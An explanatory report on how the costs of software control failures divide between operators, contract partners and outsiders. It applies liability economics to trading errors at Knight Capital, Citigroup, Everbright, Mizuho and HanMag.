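# How much of the cost of software control failures falls on third parties

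## How to work out who bears a loss

A software control failure occurs when running software does harm that its operator did not intend and did not stop in time. The operator is the firm or person that runs the software, or pushes it to other people's machines, and could have prevented the failure. Such failures date back to at least 1988, when the Morris worm, a student's experimental program, clogged much of the early internet. Trading programs have sent orders nobody wanted, as at the brokerage Knight Capital in 2012, and updates have crashed the machines they reached, as with the security firm CrowdStrike in 2024. AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on computers or in markets with little step-by-step human direction, began causing such failures in 2026.

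The operator sometimes bears nearly all the cost of a software control failure, but in other cases most of it falls on customers or on people who have no dealings with the operator. How the cost is divided affects how hard operators will work to prevent the next failure.

### Why the split matters

An externality is a cost that one party imposes on others without paying for it. Shavell (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Law*, gives an example of how liability deals with one. A precaution costs $500 and cuts the harm a party must pay for from $3,000 to $2,000. The party will probably take it, because it saves $1,000. If we change the example so that the party pays for only 40% of the harm, the precaution saves it only $400, and a self-interested party skips it. Everyone taken together is then $500 worse off than if the party had taken the precaution.

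Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives a general model of a firm that spends x on care. An accident causes harm h and has probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best x for society minimizes x + p(x)h, but a firm that must pay d after an accident chooses x to minimize x + p(x)d. The firm therefore takes the right amount of care when d equals h, too little when d is smaller, and too much when d is larger.

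A firm stops spending on care when another dollar would save it only a dollar. If it bears all the harm, it stops when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected harm, which is the best stopping point for society as a whole. If it bears a tenth of the harm, it stops much sooner, when another dollar would still prevent ten dollars of expected harm. If it pays ten times the harm, it keeps spending until another dollar would prevent only ten cents of expected harm.

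*The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, applies this reasoning to computer security. It argues that firms weigh only their own costs and benefits, so they rationally spend too little on protecting systems whose failure would hurt others. Its share-price data loosely fit the argument. After 35 breaches of personal data, the breached firms' market value fell by an average of 0.56% in a week, compared with 6.32% after five thefts of firms' own intellectual property. The Council took the smaller fall as a sign that stolen personal data is mainly an externality, for which investors barely penalise the firm. The size of the gap is very uncertain because the sample includes only five thefts of intellectual property.

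### Operators, contract partners and outsiders

Third parties are everyone harmed by a failure other than the operator and its owners. Shareholders count as part of the operator because they bear its losses. Third parties who had an agreement with the operator, such as a business that licensed its software, are contract partners. Those who had no agreement with it are outsiders, such as a passenger whose airline ran the software or a patient whose hospital did.

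Customers can pay less for a risky product or buy elsewhere, but third parties have no price to bargain over. In Shavell's model, when customers can see the risk, their pressure alone leads a firm to take the right level of care, even without liability. But if they know only the average risk across the industry, a careful firm cannot charge more for its care, and without liability it takes none. Software buyers are probably closer to this second case, since few of them can inspect how a vendor tests its updates.

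Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, looked for evidence of this pressure in share prices. They took 40 cases between 2001 and 2011 in which British authorities announced a sanction against a listed company or its subsidiary, and measured how far the company's value fell beyond the fine and compensation. In the 26 cases where the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, this extra fall averaged 2.31% of the company's value. In the 14 cases where it had harmed people who did not trade with the company, they found no significant extra fall. This fits the theory and agrees with most earlier studies. However, most of the 14 cases were lapses such as weak money-laundering checks and unreported trades, whose victims are hard to identify, so the result may not carry over to a failure that strands thousands of passengers.

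### Transfers and net loss

A transfer is a loss to one party that is an equal gain to another, and net loss is what society as a whole loses after transfers cancel out. If a trading program pays $12 for a share worth $10, the firm running it loses $2 and the seller gains $2, so the net loss is zero. Cost-benefit analysts normally separate the two. Under the US Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), they leave transfers out of the net figure but still report who gained and who lost.

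A failure usually causes both net losses and transfers. When an outage grounds an airline, the ruined holidays and idle crews are net losses. If stranded passengers buy tickets from a rival, the profit on those tickets is a transfer from one airline to the other. Adding up every victim's missed revenue will therefore overstate the net loss. Applying a multiplier to direct losses to capture knock-on effects across the economy will also overstate it, and the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to avoid this practice.

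Analysts also have to choose whose gains and losses to count. The American guidance covers US citizens, with foreign effects reported separately, while the UK government's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) covers the whole population that the government serves. Software failures cross borders too easily for either approach to work, so net loss has to mean the loss to everyone, wherever they live.

### The operator's share and the incentive ratio

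Two numbers describe how a loss divides and what it does to the operator's incentives:

Operator's share = (operator's own losses + compensation it pays) ÷ (all parties' losses before compensation)

Incentive ratio = (operator's own losses + compensation it pays + fines) ÷ net loss

In both formulas, the operator's own losses include transfers away from it, such as bad trades and business that moves to rivals. At an incentive ratio of 1, the operator loses exactly as much as society does. Below 1 it has too little reason to prevent the failure, and above 1 it has more than enough.

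In an invented example, a trading firm's program malfunctions for an hour. The firm loses $97m to its counterparties, the traders on the other side of its orders, and spends $3m on clean-up, for a total loss of $100m. Nobody else loses anything, so the firm's share of the losses is 100%. But the counterparties gain $97m, so the net loss is $3m. The incentive ratio, which is the firm's loss divided by the net loss, is 100/3, or about 33.

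Suppose a software vendor ships a faulty update that costs it $10m, its customers $100m and its customers' customers $50m. The vendor also pays $5m in compensation, so it bears $15m of the $160m total, or about 9%. If none of these losses is a transfer, the net loss is also $160m and the incentive ratio is about 0.09.

| | Trading firm | Software vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own losses | $100m | $10m |
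| Contract partners' losses | $0 | $100m |
| Outsiders' losses | $0 | $50m |
| Compensation | $0 | $5m |
| All losses | $100m | $160m |
| Net loss | $3m | $160m |
| Operator's share | 100% | 9% |
| Incentive ratio | 33 | 0.09 |

Both the share and the incentive ratio are needed. A firm's share of the loss can be a poor guide to its incentives. The trading firm bears every dollar that anyone lost, but this is 33 times the net loss. If it expects future failures to follow the same pattern, it will pay for safeguards until its last dollar prevents about three cents of net loss. The incentive ratio, in turn, doesn't show whether victims are compensated. Suppose a regulator fines the vendor $145m. The vendor's total cost rises to $160m, equal to the net loss, which brings its ratio to the ideal value of 1. Its customers and their customers are still $145m out of pocket, and its share is still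 9%.

The ratio also describes a single failure, while a firm deciding how much to spend on care considers all the failures it might have. If operators pay nothing for half of their failures, because nobody traces the harm or nobody sues, then a ratio of 1 in the other half averages out to one half overall. Shavell proposes scaling up the damages, so that an injurer who pays for a harm h with probability q owes h/q when it does pay, which here is twice the harm.

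A ratio below 1 can make a firm's incentive to take care look weaker than it is. Courts mostly apply a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Falling just short of that standard makes the firm liable for the full damages, so it may take proper care even when those damages are somewhat less than the harm.

### Counting compensation, fines, insurance and share prices

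Compensation moves a loss from the victim to the operator without changing the total. It counts as the operator's loss once the operator has paid it, and the total includes the victims' losses in full. The lawyers' hours and court time spent obtaining compensation are real resources, so they add to the net loss. Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

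A fine goes to the state and does not compensate victims, so it is not counted in the operator's share. It still costs the operator money, so it counts in the incentive ratio. It adds nothing to the net loss because the public gains what the operator pays. Where the victims are outsiders, a fine may be the main deterrent. A companion column to the British study, published on the economics site VoxEU, reaches that conclusion and argues that penalties should be much greater when the victims do not trade with the firm.

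Insurance shifts a loss to the insurer without shrinking it. Both measures therefore use losses before insurance, for victims as well as operators, and don't add an insurer's payout to the policyholder's loss. Counting losses after insurance can make the operator's share much lower. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, a 2014 theft of card data cost the retailer Home Depot about $300m, or $200m after insurance, and cost card issuers about $440m. The retailer's share was therefore 41% before insurance and 27% after it, though both percentages are rough because the retailer's costs include fines and may include settlements with some of the same card issuers. Insurance can also weaken the operator's incentive to take care. On Shavell's analysis, how much it does so depends on whether the insurer can observe that care and set the premium to match.

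Double counting is easiest with share prices. A company's market value is investors' estimate of what it owns plus the cash it will earn in future. When a failure becomes public, the fall in the share price already includes the costs investors expect from repairs, settlements, fines and lost customers. Adding those costs to the fall would count them twice.

Suppose the invented vendor's market value drops by $40m after its faulty update, and nothing else moved the price. The failure has cost it $40m in total, which already includes the $15m in known costs. The other $25m is future business that investors expect it to lose. If rivals pick up that business, the net loss stays at $160m and the incentive ratio becomes 40/160, or 0.25. The operator's share becomes 40/185, about 22%, because the $25m is added to the total losses as well as to the operator's. Armour and colleagues used the same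 subtraction. After misconduct that harmed customers or investors, companies lost 2.62% of their value. Fines and compensation accounted for 0.31 percentage points, and the remaining 2.31 were damage to reputation.

### What the figures leave out

Most of the raw figures come from the parties themselves or from models. The Council of Economic Advisers warned that survey figures may be too low because firms dislike publishing bad news, and that the firms that respond may not be typical. Multiplying an average cost by the number of victims can also produce a badly wrong estimate, because a few disasters make up most of the total loss. In the Council's sample of 290 incidents, the mean loss of market value was $498m and the median was $15m.

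Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026) point out in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements* that US-listed companies must disclose serious incidents, but few put a figure on the cost. Share prices are an unreliable substitute, since studies have found falls, no change and rises after an attack. The paper instead compares the accounts of firms hit in 338 incidents with those of similar firms in the same industries. The costs appeared late, and after ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment, operating income showed no clear drop until the third quarter after disclosure. An estimate made in the first weeks after a failure therefore probably misses a good part of the operator's own loss.

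The worst gap concerns small losses to many people. A victim has a financial reason to sue only when the harm exceeds the cost of suing. If the $50m that fell on outsiders in the vendor example consists of five million people losing $10 each, none of them will sue alone, the harm will not appear in any judgment, and quite possibly nobody will ever add it up. Omitting it raises the vendor's calculated share from 9% to 15/110, or about 14%, even though the actual harm is unchanged.

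## Knight Capital in 2012, where the firm bore almost all of the loss

Knight Capital's losses followed much the same pattern as the invented trading firm's. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its order-routing software cost it about $460m in 45 minutes, and most of the money went to the other parties to its trades. Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares at the prices it quotes, and it handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Less than five months later it agreed to merge with a rival.

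### How an unused function traded 397 million shares

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the sequence of events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault lay in a router called SMARS, which split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that count to an earlier point in the code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

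In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July it installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

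From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Senior staff could see a large position building up in an internal account with a $2m limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg as well.

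In 45 minutes, the router sent millions of orders to fill 212 customer orders, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5bn of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It was short about $3.15bn in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the router, had no firm-wide limit that could halt trading automatically, and gave staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight had never considered in its compliance reviews that the router might malfunction. It also broke two rules on short selling, because it mislabelled the runaway orders and had not arranged to borrow the shares. Knight paid a $12m penalty in what the SEC (2013) said was its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, which covers brokers'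 risk controls.

### Where the money went

Knight first put its trading loss at $440m, then reported it as $457.6m before tax in its annual report for 2012 (Knight Capital Group, *Form 10-K*). Nearly all of this was a transfer to the traders who sold to Knight at inflated prices or bought from it at depressed ones. Knight's own orders pushed prices up when it bought and down when it sold, and it then had to reverse the trades. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021) found in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs* that stocks in which Knight built up large positions moved by about 4% during the failure and took a day to return to normal.

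Goldman Sachs was probably one of the winners. Knight cut its position from about $7bn to $4.6bn by the end of the trading day, according to press reports cited by Advanced Trading, a trade publication. Goldman then bought the unwanted positions in one block at a discount. *All eyes on Knight Capital Group Inc* (2012), a post on the blog The Markets Are Open, quotes the broadcaster CNBC and puts Goldman's charge at $440m. But that was Knight's entire loss as first announced, and Knight must have lost some of it on the day's earlier trades. A 4% move on $6.65bn of positions comes to about $270m, which would leave something like $190m for everything else, including Goldman's discount. The split is rough because some stocks moved far more than 4% and Knight made many of its trades before prices had moved that far. Part of the discount paid Goldman for the risk of holding billions of dollars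 of shares it had not chosen.

The US Treasury also absorbed some of the loss. Knight recorded a tax benefit of $189.6m on a pre-tax loss of $536.7m for the year, mostly by setting the loss against its taxable profits from 2010 and 2011. At the same rate, the trading loss alone accounted for about $160m of that benefit. The traders who profited from Knight's loss owed tax on their gains, so the Treasury probably recovered a good part of this.

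### What the shareholders lost

Knight had $365m of cash at the end of June, according to InvestmentNews' *On the ropes, Knight Capital seeks buyers* (2012), less than it had just lost. Brokers must also hold a minimum of liquid capital or stop trading. On 6 August, six investors, including the private-equity firm Blackstone and the rival market maker Getco, rescued Knight with $400m. They received preferred shares convertible into 73% of the company, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*.

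This cost the old shareholders a lot of money. They held 97.8 million shares, according to Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q Quarterly Report* (2012). If those shares now made up 27% of the company, the rescuers had bought the equivalent of about 264 million shares at roughly $1.50 each. The market price that afternoon was $3.11, so the rescuers' stake was worth about $820m, twice what they had paid. Knight's accounts for the year record this discount as a "deemed dividend" of $373.4m to the rescuers.

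Knight's market value fell by more than $750m in two days, according to *Knight Capital Group, Inc*, a case summary by Saxena White, a law firm that sued on behalf of shareholders. The trading loss, which was about $300m after tax relief, and the rescuers' $373m bargain together account for most of that fall. The comparison is rough because the shares fell before anyone knew the terms of the rescue, but it suggests that the old shareholders lost at least as much to the rescuers as to the runaway trades.

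Knight's shareholders never recovered their loss. The shares had not closed below $10.35 in 2011 or the first half of 2012, but stood at $3.74 in February 2013. An index of US brokers' shares rose by about a quarter during 2012, so a weak market doesn't explain the drop. In December 2012 Getco agreed to combine with Knight in a deal that FX Markets' *Knight Capital and Getco merger to close in Q2* estimated at about $1.4bn, and the merger closed in July 2013.

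In July 2015 a court approved a $13m settlement of the shareholders' lawsuit. The settlement equalled less than 2% of the fall in market value, and it went to people who had owned the firm, not to third parties.

### What others lost

Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%. Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, gives the example of Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14. The New York Stock Exchange later cancelled the Wizzard trades at such extreme prices. Most other trades at distorted prices stood, including those between investors who had no dealings with Knight. The SEC noted that some traders got worse prices because of Knight and others got better ones, but it did not estimate either amount, and nobody else seems to have added up the losses.

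An early draft by Mehmet Sağlam, a finance researcher at the University of Cincinnati, estimated that the failure cost large investors, such as pension funds, roughly $100m. The brokerage Themis Trading summarised the draft in a blog post, *We Feel Your Pain. Come Have a Wee Cuddle…* (2015). Sağlam used customers' orders from one large bank and estimated that the failure added about 18 basis points (0.18%) to the cost of carrying out an order, which is normally about 3 basis points. In a later version of the work, Bogousslavsky and colleagues also found that these costs stayed high for more than a week. The $100m is the only dollar estimate of outsiders' losses, and it is based on a draft and a single bank's customers. It is also mostly a transfer, since the extra cost that one investor pays is usually another trader's gain.

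The failure also made options on the affected stocks more expensive to trade. Linn and Kapadia (2019), in *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices for these options widened by as much as a third. They did not measure the total cost to investors.

Knight said the erroneous orders had not hurt its clients, who were its contract partners (quoted in The Global Treasurer, *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch*, 2012). This is plausible because the unwanted shares ended up in Knight's own account. But some clients had to send their orders elsewhere while Knight's survival was in doubt, and two large brokerages came back only after the rescue. No figure exists for what this cost them, but it was probably small because rival market makers were ready to take the business.

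Knight's lenders were also contract partners. Its $375m of convertible notes, a form of debt, fell to 67 cents on the dollar, a paper loss of about $124m. Holders who waited avoided that loss because of the rescue, but anyone who sold in the panic took it.

Exchanges cancelled trades in only a few stocks and let Knight's other trades stand. A year later, Themis Trading complained that other firms had been treated more leniently. Cancelling all of Knight's trades would have moved much of its loss onto the people who had traded with it, some of whom had already resold the shares.

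### Estimating the share and the ratio

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's own losses | $612m | $612m | $750m |
| Contract partners' losses | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Outsiders' losses | $300m | $100m | $50m |
| Operator's share | 67% | 86% | 94% |
| Net loss | $254m | $60m | $20m |
| Incentive ratio | 2.5 | 10 | 38 |

The $612m is the trading loss plus two other costs from Knight's annual report: a $143.0m writedown for its weaker brand and competitive position, and $11.2m in professional fees, some of which were for the merger. The high case uses the fall in market value instead of the $612m. Contract partners' losses are set at zero only because nobody has measured them. For outsiders, the middle case uses Sağlam's $100m, the high case uses half of that, and the low case adds a guess of $200m for people who traded with each other at distorted prices.

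The net loss is harder to estimate. The low case treats the writedown, the fees and the whole $100m as real losses to society. This surely overstates the loss, because much of Knight's lost business went to rivals and most of the extra trading costs went to other traders. The $60m and $20m are guesses at what remains after removing these transfers, chiefly lawyers' and staff time and worthwhile trades that nobody made. The fine adds $12m to Knight's costs in the first two ratios, while the fall in market value should already include whatever fine investors expected. Counting Knight's costs after tax relief would lower the bottom ratio to about 1.6, still above 1.

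Knight bore most of the losses on any of these assumptions, and probably more than four-fifths. Other traders as a group gained, because they made about $458m from Knight's bad trades and received most of the $100m that large investors lost. But the gains and losses fell on different people, and those who gained had no reason to compensate those who lost.

### Whether a strong incentive was enough

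With a ratio of about 10, Knight should in theory have spent too much on preventing such failures. It failed despite that incentive, so a strong reason to take care does not always prevent failures at trading firms.

One failure is weak evidence of carelessness, since even a careful firm will have an accident eventually. The low cost of the missing precautions is better evidence. According to the SEC, a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the failure. If each check took $1,000 of a second technician's time, then with $612m at stake, checking would pay for itself by preventing one such failure in about 600,000 installations.

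Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5m. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders too. Knight seems to have overlooked this risk rather than weighed and accepted it, and a larger potential loss does little to motivate people who don't see the danger.

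The ratio also describes only the shareholders' incentive to be careful, but managers and technicians decide how carefully a firm works, and they bear only a small part of its losses. In December 2012 Knight's chief executive agreed to accept $7.5m in cash, about a hundredth of what shareholders had lost, in place of the severance he could have claimed after the merger.

After Knight's failure, an executive at another trading firm told Markets Media that a loss of this size would have wiped out most such firms, and that his own had rechecked its systems. This is some evidence that the incentive works, at least while the danger is fresh in people's minds, but it is only one anonymous account.

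Another problem with relying on a firm's own losses is that they can't exceed what the firm is worth. If $750m was about 75% of Knight's market value, the whole company was worth about $1bn before the failure. The actual loss was enough to make Knight's auditor express substantial doubt that the firm could continue, and Knight had already run out of the money it needed to keep operating. Popper (2012) estimated in the *New York Times* that the firm lost about $10m a minute. Another hour at that rate would have used up the rest of the company's value. Any further losses would have fallen on its lenders and on the firms waiting for it to pay for its trades, and Knight's shareholders would have had no further stake in stopping them.

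## Trading errors that reached exchanges, clearing funds and other investors

Knight Capital bore nearly all of its loss because its trades stood and rescuers provided new money in time for it to pay for them. In four other trading errors, part of the loss reached other investors, a stock exchange or rival brokers. Three of the four began when someone typed a wrong value and software sent the resulting orders to market. A simple limit on order size or price would have stopped them.

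### Citigroup in 2022, where the bank could easily pay

According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial conduct regulator, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58m of European shares on 2 May 2022 but typed the amount into the wrong field, creating sell orders worth $444bn. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only 18 lines without scrolling, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Automatic blocks stopped $255bn of the orders. The other $189bn went to an algorithm that feeds large orders to the market in small pieces over a day, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4bn when the trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. The London desk had no limit on the total size of a basket of shares, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013.

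An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48m. The loss was about 3.4% of what the bank sold, close to the fall in the market, so most of it was probably a transfer to the buyers. The FCA fined the bank £27.8m. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of British banks, fined it another £33.9m, according to its *Final Notice* (2024). Together the fines came to about $78m, more than the trading loss.

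Investors who sold during the dip also lost money, mostly to whoever bought from them. Nobody seems to have added up these losses or repaid them, and Citigroup's share of the total loss depends heavily on their size. If other investors sold $2.4bn of shares at an average of 2% below the fair price, they lost $48m and Citigroup's share was 50%. If they sold a tenth as much at the same discount, Citigroup's share was 91%.

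### Everbright in 2013, where the firm hedged at other investors' expense

Everbright Securities, a Chinese brokerage, ran a program that profited from small gaps between the price of an index fund and the prices of the 180 Shanghai shares it held. When the fund cost more than its shares, the program bought all the shares, swapped them for new fund units and sold the units (欧阳, *光大乌龙指*). On 16 August 2013 a flaw in the software generated 23.4bn yuan of erroneous buy orders. Everbright bought 7.27bn yuan of shares, about $1.2bn (Cai, 2013, *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright*). The main Shanghai index rose 5.96% in about three minutes, and many investors bought shares during the surge.

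The error began at about 11:05, and Everbright did not issue an announcement until 14:19, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*. Before the announcement, it protected itself by selling index futures and fund units to investors who didn't know why the market had jumped. The Chinese regulator treated this as insider trading, fined the firm 523m yuan ($85.7m) and banned four managers from the industry for life. One of them, the head of the trading unit, was also fined 600,000 yuan and lost a lawsuit against the regulator, Asian Legal Business reported.

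Everbright's own trading loss was roughly 217m yuan, judging by the size of the surge. This assumes that the average price it paid exceeded the fair price by half of the peak rise, so that it overpaid by about 3% of 7.27bn yuan. The hedge then shifted some of this loss to the people who took the other side of the trade.

Those people could sue, and in September 2015 a Shanghai court awarded six investors between 2,220 and 200,980 yuan each and rejected two other claims, according to China Daily's *Everbright Securities ordered to compensate over insider trading* (2015). The six awards totalled at most about 1m yuan. The court also heard claims from 31 other investors. Even if each of them had won 200,980 yuan, the 37 awards would have totalled about 7m yuan, or 1.4% of the fine.

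Even these small payments were unusual. 鲍 (2023), in *证券内幕交易损害赔偿的公私法协作*, describes the Everbright suits as the only successful claims for insider-trading damages in China. The claims also depended on Everbright's hedging, so the firm might have owed other investors nothing if it had held its shares and announced the error at once. An investor who bought in the first minutes of the surge, before the hedging began, would have had a much weaker insider-trading claim, although the faulty orders had caused the loss just as directly.

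South Korea's Supreme Court held the brokerage Samsung Securities liable for an outside investor's losses after a data-entry error but limited the award to half of the assessed damages, according to The Investor's *Supreme Court holds securities firm liable for investor losses*.

### J-Com in 2005, where a court made the exchange pay a quarter

On 8 December 2005 an employee of Mizuho Securities in Tokyo meant to sell one share of the newly listed recruitment company J-Com for ¥610,000. They instead offered 610,000 shares for ¥1 each, 42 times as many as the company had issued, and dismissed a warning about the price. The legal scholar Mihoko Sumida, who translated and analysed the main judgment in the case, gives the timeline in *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade*.

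Mizuho tried to cancel the order 85 seconds after it reached the market, when buyers had taken only 1,822 shares. An unknown bug in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's system made it reject the cancellation, and further attempts also failed. Exchange staff had spotted the order within about a minute and discussed a halt, but they expected Mizuho to withdraw it. By 9:33:25 Mizuho had sold 43,535 shares, three times as many as existed. At 9:35:43 Mizuho began buying from itself to use up the rest of the order, and it finished eight seconds before the exchange called to say it would halt trading. The exchange at first blamed Mizuho for the failed cancellation but later apologised in *To All Investors and Concerned Parties*.

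Mizuho could not deliver shares that did not exist, so the clearing house, which completes trades made on the exchange, changed the terms of settlement. Mizuho paid ¥912,000 a share to get out of its position, according to Euromoney's *Japan*. Anyone who had bought at the day's lower limit of ¥572,000 made a 59% profit. Finextra's *Mizuho sues TSE over fat finger trade botch up* reports that Mizuho booked a charge of ¥40.7bn (about $350m). Some of the banks that profited agreed that they might repay the money, according to Risk.net's *TSE president resigns over Mizuho fiasco*.

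Mizuho sued the exchange for ¥41.5bn. Under their contract, the exchange was liable only for intentional or grossly negligent failures. In 2013 the Tokyo High Court ruled that the bug that had kept the order active was neither, so the exchange owed nothing for it. The system had run for more than five years without trouble, and the two sides disagreed about whether anyone could have found the bug.

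The exchange lost on a different point, its failure to halt trading. The court held that an exchange has a duty to halt trading when the market is plainly abnormal, and that staff should have seen by 9:33:30 that Mizuho had sold more shares than it could deliver. Allowing time to approve and carry out a halt, the court found that trading should have stopped by 9:35:00 and that letting it continue was gross negligence. The exchange owed damages for the losses after then, less 30% because Mizuho had no cap on order size and no second check after a warning. The award was ¥10.7bn, which implies that the court attributed about ¥15bn of Mizuho's loss to the late halt.

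Between 9:31 and 9:33 Mizuho was selling about 15,000 shares a minute, and each share sold at the lower limit cost it ¥340,000. At that pace, moving the cut-off by one minute would change the award by roughly ¥3.5bn, a third of the total. Sumida finds the court's reasons for choosing 9:35:00 unclear, and she quotes another Japanese commentator who calls the choice too abstract and arbitrary.

The exchange had paid ¥13.2bn, including interest, after losing in a lower court in 2009, according to Mondo Visione's *Notice Regarding Judgment in Litigation Against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2013). The Supreme Court ended the case in September 2015 by rejecting both sides' appeals. Mizuho then recorded a gain of ¥12.8bn, of which ¥10.7bn was damages and the rest interest, according to Mizuho Securities' *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc. (“TSE”)* (2015).

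If Mizuho is counted as the operator, it bore ¥30bn of the ¥40.7bn loss, or 74%, excluding interest. The exchange, its contract partner, bore the other 26%. But the exchange's software also failed, and the exchange could have stopped the trading. If both firms count as operators, together they bore practically the whole loss.

### HanMag in 2013, where other brokers covered the loss

HanMag Securities was a small South Korean broker that traded stock-index options with software licensed from another company. The program calculated a maximum buying price and a minimum selling price, then followed the best offers within those limits. On 12 December 2013, while setting the interest rate before the market opened, an employee of the software company divided the number of days remaining by 0 instead of 365. The program could no longer set its limits, so it followed other traders' offers at any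 price (Supreme Court of Korea, 2023). It made 39,000 loss-making trades in 143 seconds, according to PostTrade 360's *This Korean member default in 2013 is still a cautionary tale* (2025).

HanMag lost ₩46.2bn, about $45m. Its market value was only about $20m, according to *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error*, another Risk.net article. HanMag asked the Korea Exchange to withhold the payments, but the exchange paid the winning traders in full the next day.

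The exchange could do so because it also acted as a clearing house. A clearing house stands between the two sides of every trade and guarantees that each gets what it is owed. Its members, mostly brokers, post collateral against their own trades and pay into a shared fund. If a member cannot pay, the clearing house first uses that member's collateral and contribution. In many systems it then adds some of its own capital before drawing on the other members' contributions. Korea's options market skipped that step, so the other brokers' money came next and the exchange paid nothing.

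HanMag's payments and deposits covered about ₩5bn, and the fund paid the other ₩41.1bn. Most of the firms that profited returned the money, but Cassia Capital, a Singapore-registered fund that had made about ₩36bn, refused, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*. HanMag sued Cassia for ₩10bn as a first instalment. After HanMag went bankrupt, its trustee took over the case.

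Korean law usually lets a party cancel a contract it made by mistake. If the mistake was grossly negligent, the party can cancel only if the other side knew of the mistake and exploited it. The trustee argued that Cassia had placed about 100 orders at absurdly low prices as traps for a broken program. The courts found that Cassia had entered many of its orders before the market opened and had quoted prices in the same way on other days. They also found HanMag grossly negligent, partly because it had let an unlicensed company's employee enter figures that set its prices. In April 2023 the Supreme Court let the trades stand and, in a separate case, upheld the exchange's claim for ₩41.1bn against what was left of HanMag.

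The exchange recovered only ₩3.4bn, and other creditors, including staff with unpaid wages, received none of the ₩2.4bn they were owed, according to Bizhankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds*. The other brokers therefore lost about ₩37.7bn. They count as contract partners here because they and HanMag had all joined under the same exchange rules.

HanMag's share of the cost was somewhere between 13% and 33%. The lower figure is based only on the ₩46.2bn trading loss, of which about ₩6bn remains after subtracting the brokers' and creditors' losses. It would be lower still if gains returned by other firms covered some of that ₩6bn. The higher figure assumes that HanMag's owners lost the firm's whole market value, about ₩20bn, and is that amount as a share of the combined losses of owners, brokers and creditors.

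The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body whose members include many of the banks that pay into such funds, objected to how the Korean fund worked. In its *Review of clearing house risk management procedures* (2014), ISDA asked the exchange to use its own capital before the other members' money. The exchange had about ₩405bn of capital and reserves available, but only after the members' fund ran out. European rules already required a clearing house to contribute a quarter of its minimum capital, and Singapore's required a quarter of the size of the fund. ISDA also noted that contributions depended on members' average daily collateral, so a firm that traded heavily but ended each day with few open positions paid in little for the risk it created.

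The argument for this change is sound, although ISDA's members had an obvious interest in it. The exchange could have rejected orders at impossible prices, while rival brokers could not check HanMag's settings. In 2016 the exchange introduced a procedure for relief after very large errors and a switch that cancels all of a broker's open orders.

### What decides who pays

| | Citigroup | Everbright | Mizuho (J-Com) | HanMag |
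|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's trading loss | $48m | about 217m yuan (estimate) | ¥40.7bn | ₩46.2bn |
| Loss that others bore | not measured | not measured | ¥10.7bn | about ₩40bn |
| Known repayments | none | about 1m yuan at most to the first six investors | ¥10.7bn plus interest, from the exchange | ₩3.4bn to the exchange, and some traders' gains to HanMag |
| Operator's share | below 100% | below 100% | 74% | 13–33% |

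Whether a loss reaches third parties depends mostly on its size relative to the firm's capital. HanMag's loss was more than twice its market value. Knight's was about half, and the firm barely survived. Citigroup was safe partly because its algorithm sold slowly. Selling the whole $189bn at the same 3.4% discount would have lost it $6.4bn, and sales on that scale would surely have pushed prices down much further.

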